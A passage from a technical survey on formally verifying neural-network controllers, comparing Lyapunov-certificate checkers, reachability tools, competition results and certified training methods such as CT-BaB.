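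α,β-CROWN had no such trouble proving that V was positive, and there the two tools were sometimes close. For the planar drone it took 14 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the derivative method. For the robot arm it took 11 seconds, compared with 9. The arm's problem was somewhat easier for α,β-CROWN, because Wei and colleagues replaced the excluded ball around the equilibrium with a larger cube to suit its input format.

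Like dReal, the derivative method has a tolerance. If it has found no violation, it reports success once its upper and lower estimates of the minimum are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, so it could miss a violation smaller than 10⁻⁶. For the drone and the arm, the required rate of decrease near the excluded ball is below 10⁻⁶, so a run that stopped at this tolerance would not strictly prove that V decreases there. Wei and colleagues do not report whether any runs stopped this way.

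### Mixed-integer programming for ReLU networks

A ReLU is exact for a solver that can handle variables restricted to 0 or 1. Suppose the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Let b be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

The second and fourth inequalities force y = z when b = 1, and the first and third force y = 0 when b = 0. A network with k unstable neurons therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities with k binary variables like b, and a mixed-integer programming solver such as Gurobi can find the network's exact minimum output.

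The solver starts by letting each b take any value between 0 and 1. This gives the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) that α,β-CROWN uses and both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The solver then fixes each b to 0 or 1, one at a time, much as α,β-CROWN splits neurons. The bounds are at least as tight as α,β-CROWN's for the same input ranges, but each one requires solving a linear program over every neuron in the network, which takes much longer than a backward pass on a GPU. α,β-CROWN's developers use mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

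Marabou, the successor to Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, also handles ReLUs exactly. Reluplex first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the connection between each neuron's input and output, and then repairs the neurons whose values are inconsistent. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repeated repairs fail, so it may never split most neurons.

These methods require the rest of the problem to be piecewise linear. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics is not, so the user must replace it with a piecewise linear approximation and account for the error. In continuous time, the condition to be checked also includes the product of ∇V and the dynamics. Discrete time avoids this product because V(x⁺) is just V applied to the output of the dynamics. The mixed-integer studies that Wei and colleagues cite all use discrete time, with ReLU or similar networks.

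### Splitting along the regions of a ReLU network

Hyperlyve, from Purdue University, also relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, but only the Lyapunov function V has to be a ReLU network. The dynamics can be any smooth function. Hyperlyve lists every region on which V is linear and checks the Lyapunov conditions on each region separately.

Take the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ and the function V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which four ReLUs can compute. V is linear on each quadrant. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, its gradient is (1, 1), so

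V̇ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂.

The condition no longer contains the network, and its only nonlinear term is one product from the dynamics. V̇ is negative everywhere in the unit square except the origin, but it equals 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 3, so this V works only near the equilibrium. Yarbrough and colleagues trained a network with 73 regions that satisfies the conditions on the whole box [−10, 10]², apart from a tiny excluded area around the origin.

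Hyperlyve finds the regions by starting in one and crossing each face into the neighbouring regions until it finds no new ones. If the network has several layers, it subdivides each region of the first layer using the neurons of the second, and so on. These subdivisions are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processor cores. Positivity is then easy to check because a linear function takes its minimum over a region at a corner. For the decrease condition, Hyperlyve runs branch-and-bound on each region, using linear bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on.

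Listing the regions is practical when a network has few inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, Hyperlyve found 39,835 regions in 8 seconds. A network with eight inputs and 512 neurons had 6.4 million regions, which took about 16 minutes to list.

Yarbrough and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and VibeCheck, a new verifier by Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, on the same trained Lyapunov functions. The table shows their times in seconds for valid functions, with a one-hour limit.

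| System | State variables | Neural controller | α,β-CROWN | VibeCheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Yes | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | No | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 143 |
| Epidemic | 5 | No | 140 | Over 3,600 | 3.2 |
| Epidemic | 6 | No | 21.8 | Over 3,600 | 3.4 |
| Epidemic | 7 to 10 | No | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 3.2 to 3.3 |

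Yarbrough and colleagues gave the competing tools a reasonable setup. Those tools ran on GPUs, while Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core CPU. They also turned on complete clipping in α,β-CROWN and used a branching method that worked better than splitting the box.

But the test uses the kind of function Hyperlyve was designed for. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at every boundary between regions, and linear bounds fit a jump poorly. Someone working with α,β-CROWN in continuous time would normally choose a smooth V, as Li and colleagues did.

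In a second experiment, which is closer to normal use, each method trained its own Lyapunov function for a fixed controller. On the pendulum, Li and colleagues' method took 395 seconds to prepare and 200 seconds to certify, while Hyperlyve took 11 seconds in total. LyZNet took 318 seconds and FOSSIL took 703. On the robot arm, Hyperlyve succeeded in 53 minutes, and none of the others produced a useful certificate. Li and colleagues designed their method to train the controller as well, so fixing the controller removed one of its advantages.

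The ten-variable epidemic result is less impressive than its dimension suggests, because the Lyapunov networks had only 24 neurons and the one for ten variables had about 100 regions. The number of regions can rise quickly with network size. In an earlier paper, also titled *Hyperlyve*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) tested networks on a four-variable system. A network with 50 neurons had 14,474 regions, and one with 80 had 876,655. Their method checked the larger network in 25 minutes, while α,β-CROWN did not finish in two hours.

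That earlier version of Hyperlyve, from May 2026, handled only networks with one hidden layer and did not give a strict proof. It searched for violations of the decrease condition with a sampling optimiser, which is certain to find the true maximum in each region only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Its reported times are therefore for a thorough search, while α,β-CROWN's are for proofs. On the system ẋᵢ = −xᵢ³ with ten variables, Hyperlyve's search took 115 seconds and α,β-CROWN's proof took 740 seconds. The November version of Hyperlyve replaced the sampling with proven bounds.

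Hyperlyve proves that V falls throughout the box, but it does not check that trajectories stay there. Like the older two-step method, it therefore proves convergence only from sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box. Yarbrough and colleagues overstate Hyperlyve's result when they say that it and FOSSIL certify the whole box, while LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues certify only a region of attraction.

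### Sums of squares and semidefinite programs

If F is a polynomial, a proof may need no splitting at all. Take the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x². Then

−V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴ = 2x²(1 − x²).

On the interval from −1 to 1, both factors are non-negative, so V never rises. The proof covers the equilibrium and the ends of the interval, where the margin is exactly zero and would be hard to verify by branch-and-bound.

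The sum-of-squares method searches for such factorisations automatically. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever V ≤ ρ, it looks for polynomials s₀ and s₁ with

p = s₀ + s₁(ρ − V),

where s₀ and s₁ are both sums of squares and therefore never negative. In the example, s₀ = 0, s₁ = 2x² and ρ = 1. A polynomial s is a sum of squares exactly when s = zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials such as 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem, so local minima cause no trouble.

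The matrix Q grows with both the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. For degree 6, it has 10 rows with two variables and 455 with twelve. For degree 8 with twelve variables, it has 1,820. For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial in the number of variables, whereas the number of boxes in a grid grows exponentially. But a proof may require a high degree, and the method gives no way to know in advance how high.

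*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* notes that the method generally applies only if the dynamics, the control inputs and the certificate are all polynomials. This is the main obstacle for neural controllers. The user can handle a sine by treating sin θ and cos θ as two variables whose squares add up to 1, but a tanh controller needs a polynomial approximation with a proven error bound.

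Even a stable system with polynomial dynamics may have no global polynomial Lyapunov function. The system used above to illustrate Hyperlyve, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, converges from every starting state, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that it has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. One can exist on a bounded region, and FOSSIL found one for the box [−10, 10]² in 12 seconds.

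Semidefinite programs can also handle ReLU networks, because y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to the quadratic conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. These conditions can capture relations between neurons that linear bounds miss. In the previous section, H(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x) was always 0.1, but without splitting or cuts α,β-CROWN could prove only that it was at least −0.4. Let y₁ and y₂ be the two ReLU outputs, and let d = y₁ − y₂/2. The equations y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = 2xy₂ give

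d² = xy₁ + xy₂/2 − y₁y₂.

Both y₁(y₂ − 2x) and y₂(y₁ − x) are non-negative, so y₁y₂ is at least 2xy₁ and at least xy₂. It is therefore at least their average, xy₁ + xy₂/2. This gives d² ≤ 0, so d = 0 and H = 0.1. A semidefinite program that includes these products can find this proof without splitting.

A semidefinite relaxation uses a matrix with a row for every neuron. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the matrix has 306 rows and about 47,000 distinct entries, which the solver has to optimise together. Linear bounds are looser, but a GPU can compute them for thousands of subdomains in the time it takes to solve one semidefinite program.

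### The yearly competition

In each of the comparisons above, the developers of the newer tool ran the experiments and chose the problems. VNN-COMP is more independent. The report on the 2025 competition (Kaulen et al.) has eleven authors. Six belong to teams that competed against the winner, α,β-CROWN, and none of the eleven is listed as a member of the α,β-CROWN team.

The tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team can choose one with or without a GPU. Teams must fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test problems. The best tool on each problem set scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a large set counts no more than a small one. Tools get no extra points for answering faster within the time limit. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, or the organisers count its answer as wrong. If a property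 is violated but every tool that answers reports that it holds, this rule can't detect the error.

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 problem sets in the regular track, which consists of sets that at least half of the participants voted to include, and nine in an extended track. The final order was:

1. α,β-CROWN
2. NeuralSAT (George Mason University)
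3. PyRAT
4. CORA
5. NNV (Vanderbilt University)
6. nnenum (Stony Brook University)
7. SobolBox

NeuralSAT combines linear bounds with a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids that combination later, much as α,β-CROWN's BICCOS cuts do. In 2026, VibeCheck came second to α,β-CROWN.

The ranking is only indirect evidence about control problems, because most of the problem sets concern a network on its own. The lsnc set is an exception, with Lyapunov conditions for a planar drone, but the 2025 entries for CORA and nnenum listed no Lyapunov problems. The time limits for a whole problem set can total at most six hours, so Zhou and colleagues' 22-hour drone proof would not fit. The competition therefore favours tools that verify moderately hard problems quickly and does not test them on the largest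 control problems.

The table below summarises the methods. The last column gives the largest state dimension at which each method completed a decrease check in the tests described in this section and the previous one.

| Method | Functions it accepts | Complete? | Largest state dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | Polynomials, sines, exponentials, tanh and similar | Up to the tolerance δ | 7 without a controller, 3 with a neural controller |
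| Mixed-integer programming and Marabou | ReLU networks with piecewise linear dynamics | Yes | Not tested |
| Sums of squares | Polynomials | Not at a fixed degree | Not tested |
| Derivative bounds | Smooth certificate and dynamics, controller with a limited slope | Up to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 8 with a neural controller |
| Hyperlyve | ReLU certificate with smooth dynamics and controller | Yes, outside a small excluded region | 10 without a controller, 4 with a neural controller |
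| α,β-CROWN | Most networks and common formulas | Yes, unless the minimum is exactly zero | 10 without a controller, 6 with a neural controller (thin shell only) |

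## How are guarantees computed for a controller running over time?

A Lyapunov or barrier proof checks a single step and needs a certificate. Reachability analysis works without one by following the whole set of starting states through the closed loop for as long as the specification lasts, so it suits specifications with a time limit.

The reachable set at a given step contains every state the system can be in at that step. Tools can rarely compute it exactly when the dynamics or the controller is nonlinear, so they compute an enclosure, which is a simpler set that contains it. The procedure is a loop:

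1. Take the set of starting states as the first enclosure.
2. Find a set that contains the next state of every state in the current enclosure.
3. Make that set the current enclosure and return to step 2.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that the enclosures are sound. The first enclosure contains all the starting states, and if one enclosure contains every reachable state, the next one does too.

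The tool proves safety by checking that no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. It proves that the system reaches a goal by checking that the enclosure at the required time lies entirely inside the goal. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the tool returns "unknown", because the system may never reach the overlapping states.

The bounding library behind α,β-CROWN can carry out step 2. As Li and colleagues describe, it computes lower and upper bounds on each variable of the next state, and the resulting box becomes the input for the following time step. This takes little computation, but the boxes can grow much faster than the sets they enclose.

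### Why boxes grow

An undamped spring can be described by two state variables, its position and its suitably scaled velocity. Each time step then rotates the state around the origin, by 45° in this example. If both variables can start anywhere between −1 and 1, the starting set is a square.

After one step, the reachable set is the same square standing on a corner, and it extends to ±1.41 along each axis. The smallest box around it has twice its area. The system cannot reach the corners of this box, but the next step starts from the whole box, so the next box extends to ±2. Each step multiplies the box's width by 1.41. After eight steps, the true set has rotated back to the original square, but the box extends to ±16 and has 256 times the area.

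Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Shorter steps make it worse, because the tool draws a new box more often. With steps of 1°, the box is about 480 times too wide after one full turn.

The effect can also hide convergence. Suppose each step shrinks the state by 10% as well as rotating it. After eight steps, every state is within ±0.43 along each axis, but the boxes have grown to ±6.9.

Splitting the starting set into pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces needed rises steeply with time. In the undamped example, keeping the combined boxes within ±1.1 takes 22,500 pieces after one turn and 6.5 million after two.

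Boxes also lose the connection between the state and the controller's action. In the one-variable system from the earlier sections, x⁺ = 1.2x − u, and the controller's push u equals x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The next state is therefore 0.2x, which lies within ±0.1. If the tool records only that x and u are both within ±0.5, it must also allow for x = 0.5 with u = −0.5, and the enclosure grows to ±1.1. After a second step the enclosure is ±1.82, but the true state is within ±0.02.

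### Sets that keep the connections

A zonotope avoids both problems by describing all the variables in terms of shared factors, each between −1 and 1. The starting square is x₁ = α₁, x₂ = α₂. After a rotation by 45° it becomes

x₁ = 0.71α₁ − 0.71α₂, x₂ = 0.71α₁ + 0.71α₂.

This is exactly the rotated square, because the same α₁ and α₂ appear in both formulas. After eight steps the formulas return to x₁ = α₁, x₂ = α₂, so the enclosure has not grown. In the one-variable example, the tool would record x = 0.5α and u = 0.5α, which gives x⁺ = 0.1α.

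Zonotopes are exact only for linear operations. For a sine or a tanh, tools use a linear approximation and add a new term, with its own factor, to cover the error. These terms accumulate, so tools regularly merge some of them into a box, which brings back part of the wrapping effect.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. For example, x₁ = α, x₂ = α² describes a piece of a parabola exactly. A Taylor model similarly expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

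Most of these tools derive their polynomials from Taylor series, which are very accurate near one point but can fail on a wide set. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around zero converges only when |x| is below 0.2. At degree 10, the enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times too wide, and higher degrees make it wider. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure only 1.3 times too wide. The difference matters for controllers that switch sharply but smoothly between modes. When the closed loop contains only polynomials, the two methods give identical results.

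### Covering the time between control updates

A real machine moves continuously, but its controller updates the action only at intervals. Tools therefore alternate between bounding the network's output over the current enclosure and following the differential equation, with the action held constant, until the next update. They usually split the second calculation into several shorter time steps.

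*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes how a Taylor model covers every moment of such a step. The solution of the differential equation equals the starting state plus the integral of the dynamics along the trajectory. The tool builds a polynomial that nearly satisfies this equation and chooses a trial interval for the error. It then substitutes the polynomial and the interval into the integral. If the resulting error fits inside the trial interval, the true solution is guaranteed to lie within the polynomial plus that interval. Otherwise, the tool tries a wider interval.

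Even with these methods, errors build up over time. Shen and Chou compared their enclosures for a drone with a neural controller against sets of simulated states. The median enclosure had 1.9 times the simulated volume over their usual time span and 18.6 times over a span five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the ranges of the three angles into a total of eight pieces reduced the longer-span ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

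### Four tools and what they propagate

The four tools in the 2026 ARCH competition differ mainly in the sets they carry from step to step:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the dynamics.
- CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the dynamics. It also splits the starting set and processes the pieces in parallel.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics.
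- immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, treats the limits of the set as the state of a larger system. Simulating that system once gives an enclosure for every trajectory. It can use boxes or more general polytopes.

immrax is fast, but its boxes can be very loose. When Shen and Chou ran it on a drone, up to 95% of its enclosures overflowed to infinity. Their own tool took about as long and gave much tighter sets.

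To falsify a specification, CORA and JuliaReach take a simulated run that violates it and enclose that single run with reachability analysis, which rules out a numerical error in the simulation.

### The 2026 competition

The competition has 12 benchmark problems, some with several controllers or scenarios. Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on the same server, with 64 processor cores and no listed GPU. The lack of a GPU may have put CROWN-Reach and immrax at a disadvantage, since both can use one. The organisers do not rank the tools, and each team tunes its own settings.

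CORA attempted 23 variants of the problems, more than any other tool. At least one tool verified or falsified 21 of them on the full starting set. The table shows the times for some variants and, where the team divided the starting set into a fixed grid, the number of pieces. It omits immrax because immrax's results assume a controller that adjusts the action continuously.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
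|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12 pieces) | 66 s (240 pieces) |
| Wheeled robot reaching a target | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21 pieces) |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Unknown | 67 s (225 pieces) | 14 min (72 pieces) |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s (640 pieces) | Not verified |
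| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25 pieces) | 7.6 s |
| Drone | 12 | 33 s | 58 min (1,024 pieces) | Unknown |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 227 s, smaller starting set | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

immrax gave results for six variants. It verified four of them, in between 0.04 and 33 seconds. Its result for the rigid body is unclear, because Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their table but describe it as verified in the text.

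### The drone with twelve state variables

The drone's state consists of three position coordinates, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. A network with three layers of 64 neurons updates the commands ten times a second. The drone starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4 and must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, or 50 control steps.

The drone problem is easier than its dimension suggests, because only the positions and velocities are uncertain at the start. The angles and rotation rates are exactly zero. The position coordinates also do not appear on the right-hand side of the drone's equations of motion, so they affect its movement only through the controller.

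Sasaki and colleagues don't mention any splitting for CORA's 33-second proof. CROWN-Reach got its 1,024 pieces by splitting the range of each position coordinate into eight and one of the velocity ranges in half. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days on the same server.

JuliaReach succeeded only when the six ranges were narrowed to a hundredth of their width. Sasaki and colleagues report no results for widths in between, so somewhat wider ranges might also work.

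CORA's advantage here may come from using one kind of set throughout, which preserves the connections between state and action. But CORA was the only one of the three tools that failed on the double pendulum, so its representation is not always the best choice.

Reachable sets can be quick to compute even with many more variables if the starting set is small and the time span is short. Shen and Chou computed enclosures of the reachable sets for two seconds of flight by six linked drones, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds on a GPU. Positions and velocities started within ±0.05, and the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the simulated sets in the position coordinates. Shen and Chou did not check a specification in this test.

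### Where four variables are already hard

The cart and pole has only four variables, but its controller updates the action every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Each of these 500 control steps, ten times as many as for the drone, can add error. The target is also very small, since the cart can start up to 0.1 from the middle of its track but must stay within 0.001 of the middle for the last two seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, and it covers starting ranges 40% as wide as specified.

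Spacecraft docking remains unsolved. The spacecraft must keep its speed below 0.2 + 0.002054d for 40 seconds, where d is its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin is also thin at the start. At the closest starting point, d is 99 and the limit is 0.403, while the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, so an enclosure 2% too wide can cross the limit immediately. JuliaReach verified the problem with half the range for each velocity, which reduces the fastest starting speed to 0.198. CORA's enclosure also grew out of control over the 40 seconds, so the thin margin is only part of the explanation.

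In the navigation problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. The organisers supply two networks of the same size, one trained in the standard way and one trained on sets of states to make it more robust. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard controller, but 2.3 seconds for the robust one. The physics, starting set and specification are the same, so the controller alone accounts for the 180-fold difference.

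### Little change since 2025

The 2025 competition used the same 12 problems and hardware as the 2026 one. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four returning tools verified, falsified and failed on essentially the same problems in both years. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives times on the drone problem of 30 seconds for CORA and 3,485 seconds for CROWN-Reach, almost the same as in 2026. JuliaReach became faster after its developers reworked its Taylor-model software, and its time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

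The networks are also small, each with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can handle much larger networks when they analyse the network alone.

### CLIPPER: branch-and-bound on the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, which Stanford researchers introduced in September 2026, applies the methods of α,β-CROWN to many time steps together. It connects one copy of the closed loop for each time step, so that each copy's output is the next copy's input (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). Fifty steps become one computation graph with 50 copies of the controller. The graph's only inputs are the starting state and any disturbances.

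The verifier can then pass linear bounds backward through the whole graph without forming a box at each step. In the rotation example, the eight rotations would cancel and the bounds on the final state would be exact.

However, CLIPPER gets the input ranges for its linear relaxations by first running the ordinary procedure with a box at every step, so very wide boxes make the relaxations loose too. CLIPPER also uses the boxed procedure by default for the proof itself, and uses the longer graph only for steps where the boxed check fails.

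CLIPPER bounds the dynamics by calculating upper and lower limits for each nonlinear function on a grid of points. It then chooses a slope for a plane and shifts the plane until it lies below all the lower limits, and finds an upper plane in the same way. This method bounds an expression such as v cos θ as a whole. On the wheeled robot, bounding the cosine and the product separately gave sets with less than a third of the volume but took seven times as long.

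When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's input range or the range of a state variable at any time step. For example, it can separately analyze the cases where the robot's heading at step 15 is above or below some angle. With 96 pieces on each of two problems, this made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 25% and 15% longer.

CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition problems. The wheeled robot's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass. Most of the error came from the dynamics.

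### How CLIPPER compares

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 variants of the 2025 competition problems. They replaced the continuous dynamics with fixed time steps of length δ, using x⁺ = x + δẋ. The table gives times in seconds for the eight variants that they treat as true. A dash means the tool did not reach a proof. OvertPoly is an earlier tool from the same group that uses mixed-integer programming.

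| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | – | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | – | 6.1 | 562 |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3.5 | – | 2.4 | 20.0 | Unsupported |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 865 | 265 | – | – | Unsupported |
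| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | Unsupported |
| Drone | 12 | – | – | – | – | Unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | – | – | – | – | Unsupported |

CLIPPER is much faster than OvertPoly and accepts a much wider range of controllers. Its lead over CORA is small: it proved six true specifications and CORA proved five. Akinwande and colleagues report a wider lead, with ten variants solved by CLIPPER and eight by CORA, but those counts include variants with false specifications, for which "solved" only means that the tool computed a set.

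The other tools are also not usually run with fixed time steps. CROWN-Reach has no mode for them, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its code. The modified version failed on five problems that CROWN-Reach verifies in the competition. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the drone in continuous time, but no tool verified it with fixed steps. Both tools also verify the single pendulum and two versions of the cart on a spring in continuous time, but with fixed steps these systems violate their specifications.

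The remaining result for the cart on a spring does not fit the published description of the problem. The cart starts at a position p between 0.6 and 0.7 with a velocity v between −0.7 and −0.6, and its position must stay above −2. With the published time step of one second, its position after three steps is 2(v − p) plus at most 0.3, whatever the controller does. This is at most −2.1 from every starting state, so the cart always violates the specification. Five tools nevertheless certified it, so they presumably used a different time step.

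CLIPPER's main remaining weakness is that it still reports each reachable set as a box. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the wheeled robot and the navigation problems, where the set rotates as the robot turns.

They also tried CLIPPER on a car that brakes for an obstacle using camera images generated by a neural network. An earlier study had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER's developers settled 1,116 of these. For 1,105 of them, they needed only a short calculation showing that drag would slow the car enough to avoid the obstacle even if the controller never braked. Analysing the network settled the other 11, and 2,752 are still undecided.

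## Can a controller be trained so that it is easier to verify?

Training can change the margin m by which the condition holds and the curvature H of the function F that the verifier has to bound, both of which affect how long a proof takes. In the earlier estimate for n state variables, a linear bound works on boxes up to 2√(m/(Hn)) wide. If training makes the smallest margin four times larger, the boxes can be twice as wide and the verifier needs 2ⁿ times fewer of them, or 64 times fewer with six variables.

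Training a controller to perform well does not by itself produce such margins. Simulation tests only the controller, whereas a proof also needs a certificate that meets its condition at every state. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained stabilizing controllers and Lyapunov functions for a cart and pole and for a planar drone without the final stage that removes violations. All sampled trajectories converged, but every Lyapunov function violated its condition somewhere. With the final stage included, α,β-CROWN verified the cart and pole in every run.

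A trajectory can pass through a state where V rises slightly and still converge, so simulation is unlikely to reveal these violations. The violating states may also form very thin sets. In the one-variable example, setting ρ slightly too high left two strips of violating states, each 0.065 wide, in a box 6 wide.

### Training on counterexamples

The standard remedy is to train the networks, search for states that violate the condition, add those states to the training data and repeat until the search finds none. Earlier researchers ran an SMT or mixed-integer solver in every round to find the violations. Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent instead, which takes far less computation, and ran α,β-CROWN only after training. Theirs was the first large use of α,β-CROWN to prove the decrease condition for neural controllers. Each round of training has three steps:

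1. Find the lowest value of V on the faces of the box by gradient descent, and set ρ somewhat above it, so that the certified set can run up to the faces.
2. Start from many random states in the box and move each in the direction that increases the violation.
3. Add the resulting states to the training data, and adjust the controller and the Lyapunov function together to reduce the violations.

Training only to reduce violations can shrink the certified set to almost nothing, because a smaller set has fewer states that could violate the condition. Yang and colleagues therefore choose some states that the set should contain and penalise values of V above ρ there. They also penalise large weights, which keeps the networks' outputs from changing too quickly. When the controller relies on a state estimator, they add a penalty on the estimator's errors, without which training often diverged.

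Yang and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum, a vehicle following a path and a planar drone. The networks were small. The drone's controller had two layers of eight neurons, and its Lyapunov function was quadratic. The proofs took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for the vehicle and 1.1 hours for the drone, which has six state variables. They also produced the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that rely on a neural network to estimate the system's state. These proofs took 94 seconds for a pendulum that senses only its angle and 8.9 hours for a drone with lidar, which required the verifier to search over eight variables.

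The drone results also depended on requiring V to decrease only inside the sublevel set. When Yang and colleagues required it to decrease throughout the box, the search kept finding violations no matter how long they trained.

They also used α,β-CROWN to check networks that Wu and colleagues had trained in 2023 and verified by mixed-integer programming. Verification took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart and pole, and 217 seconds instead of 1,935 for a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically. However, the aircraft proof had a gap. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only a small cube around the equilibrium, but their code excluded every state in which any one variable was within 0.1 of zero, which is 47% of the box. With the code corrected, Wu and colleagues' training method no longer succeeded on the aircraft.

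### Putting the verifier's bound into the loss

Even a network with no violations can be hard to verify, because the bounds may be loose. Take the function from the section on α,β-CROWN and give it an adjustable weight w ≥ 0:

H(x) = 0.1 + w·ReLU(x) − 0.5w·ReLU(2x).

The two ReLU terms cancel, so H is 0.1 at every state for every w, and training on individual states gives no reason to change w. But the best lower bound that α,β-CROWN can compute on [−1, 1] without splitting or cuts is 0.1 − w/2. It is −0.4 for w = 1 and positive only when w is below 0.2. A training loss that penalises negative bounds would reduce w until the proof succeeds in one pass. Yang and colleagues' penalty on large weights would also reduce w, but it applies to all weights, including those the controller needs.

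Training on the verifier's bounds is called certified training. It is possible because each step of the bound calculation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to tighten the result. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, applied it to Lyapunov conditions with a method called CT-BaB. Let g(x) measure how badly the state x violates the condition, so that the claim is g(x) ≤ 0 throughout the box. For each subdomain B, the verifier computes an upper bound ḡ(B) on the violation, and a gradient search finds the worst state x_B that it can. The loss is

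L = average over B of [ReLU(ḡ(B) + ε) + λ·ReLU(g(x_B) + ε)] + a penalty if the certified set is too small.

The first term makes the subdomain easier to verify, and the second removes actual violations. Shi and colleagues set both ε and λ to 0.0001, so the bound has far more weight than the individual states.

A bound over the whole box would be too loose to guide training, so CT-BaB starts with tens of thousands of subdomains. It regularly halves those where it cannot yet prove the condition, splitting along whichever variable reduces the loss most. For the planar drone, the number of subdomains grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, the bounds proved the condition on 95.6% of them. α,β-CROWN then started from these subdomains instead of the original box and split the unproved ones further.

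The table compares CT-BaB with the counterexample method of Yang and colleagues. Each entry gives training time plus verification time, except in the last column, which shows how many times larger CT-BaB's certified region is by volume.

| System | Variables searched | Counterexample training | CT-BaB | Gain in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
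| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum with estimator | 4 | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Planar drone | 6 | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 17 times |
| Planar drone with lidar and estimator | 8 | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 164 times |

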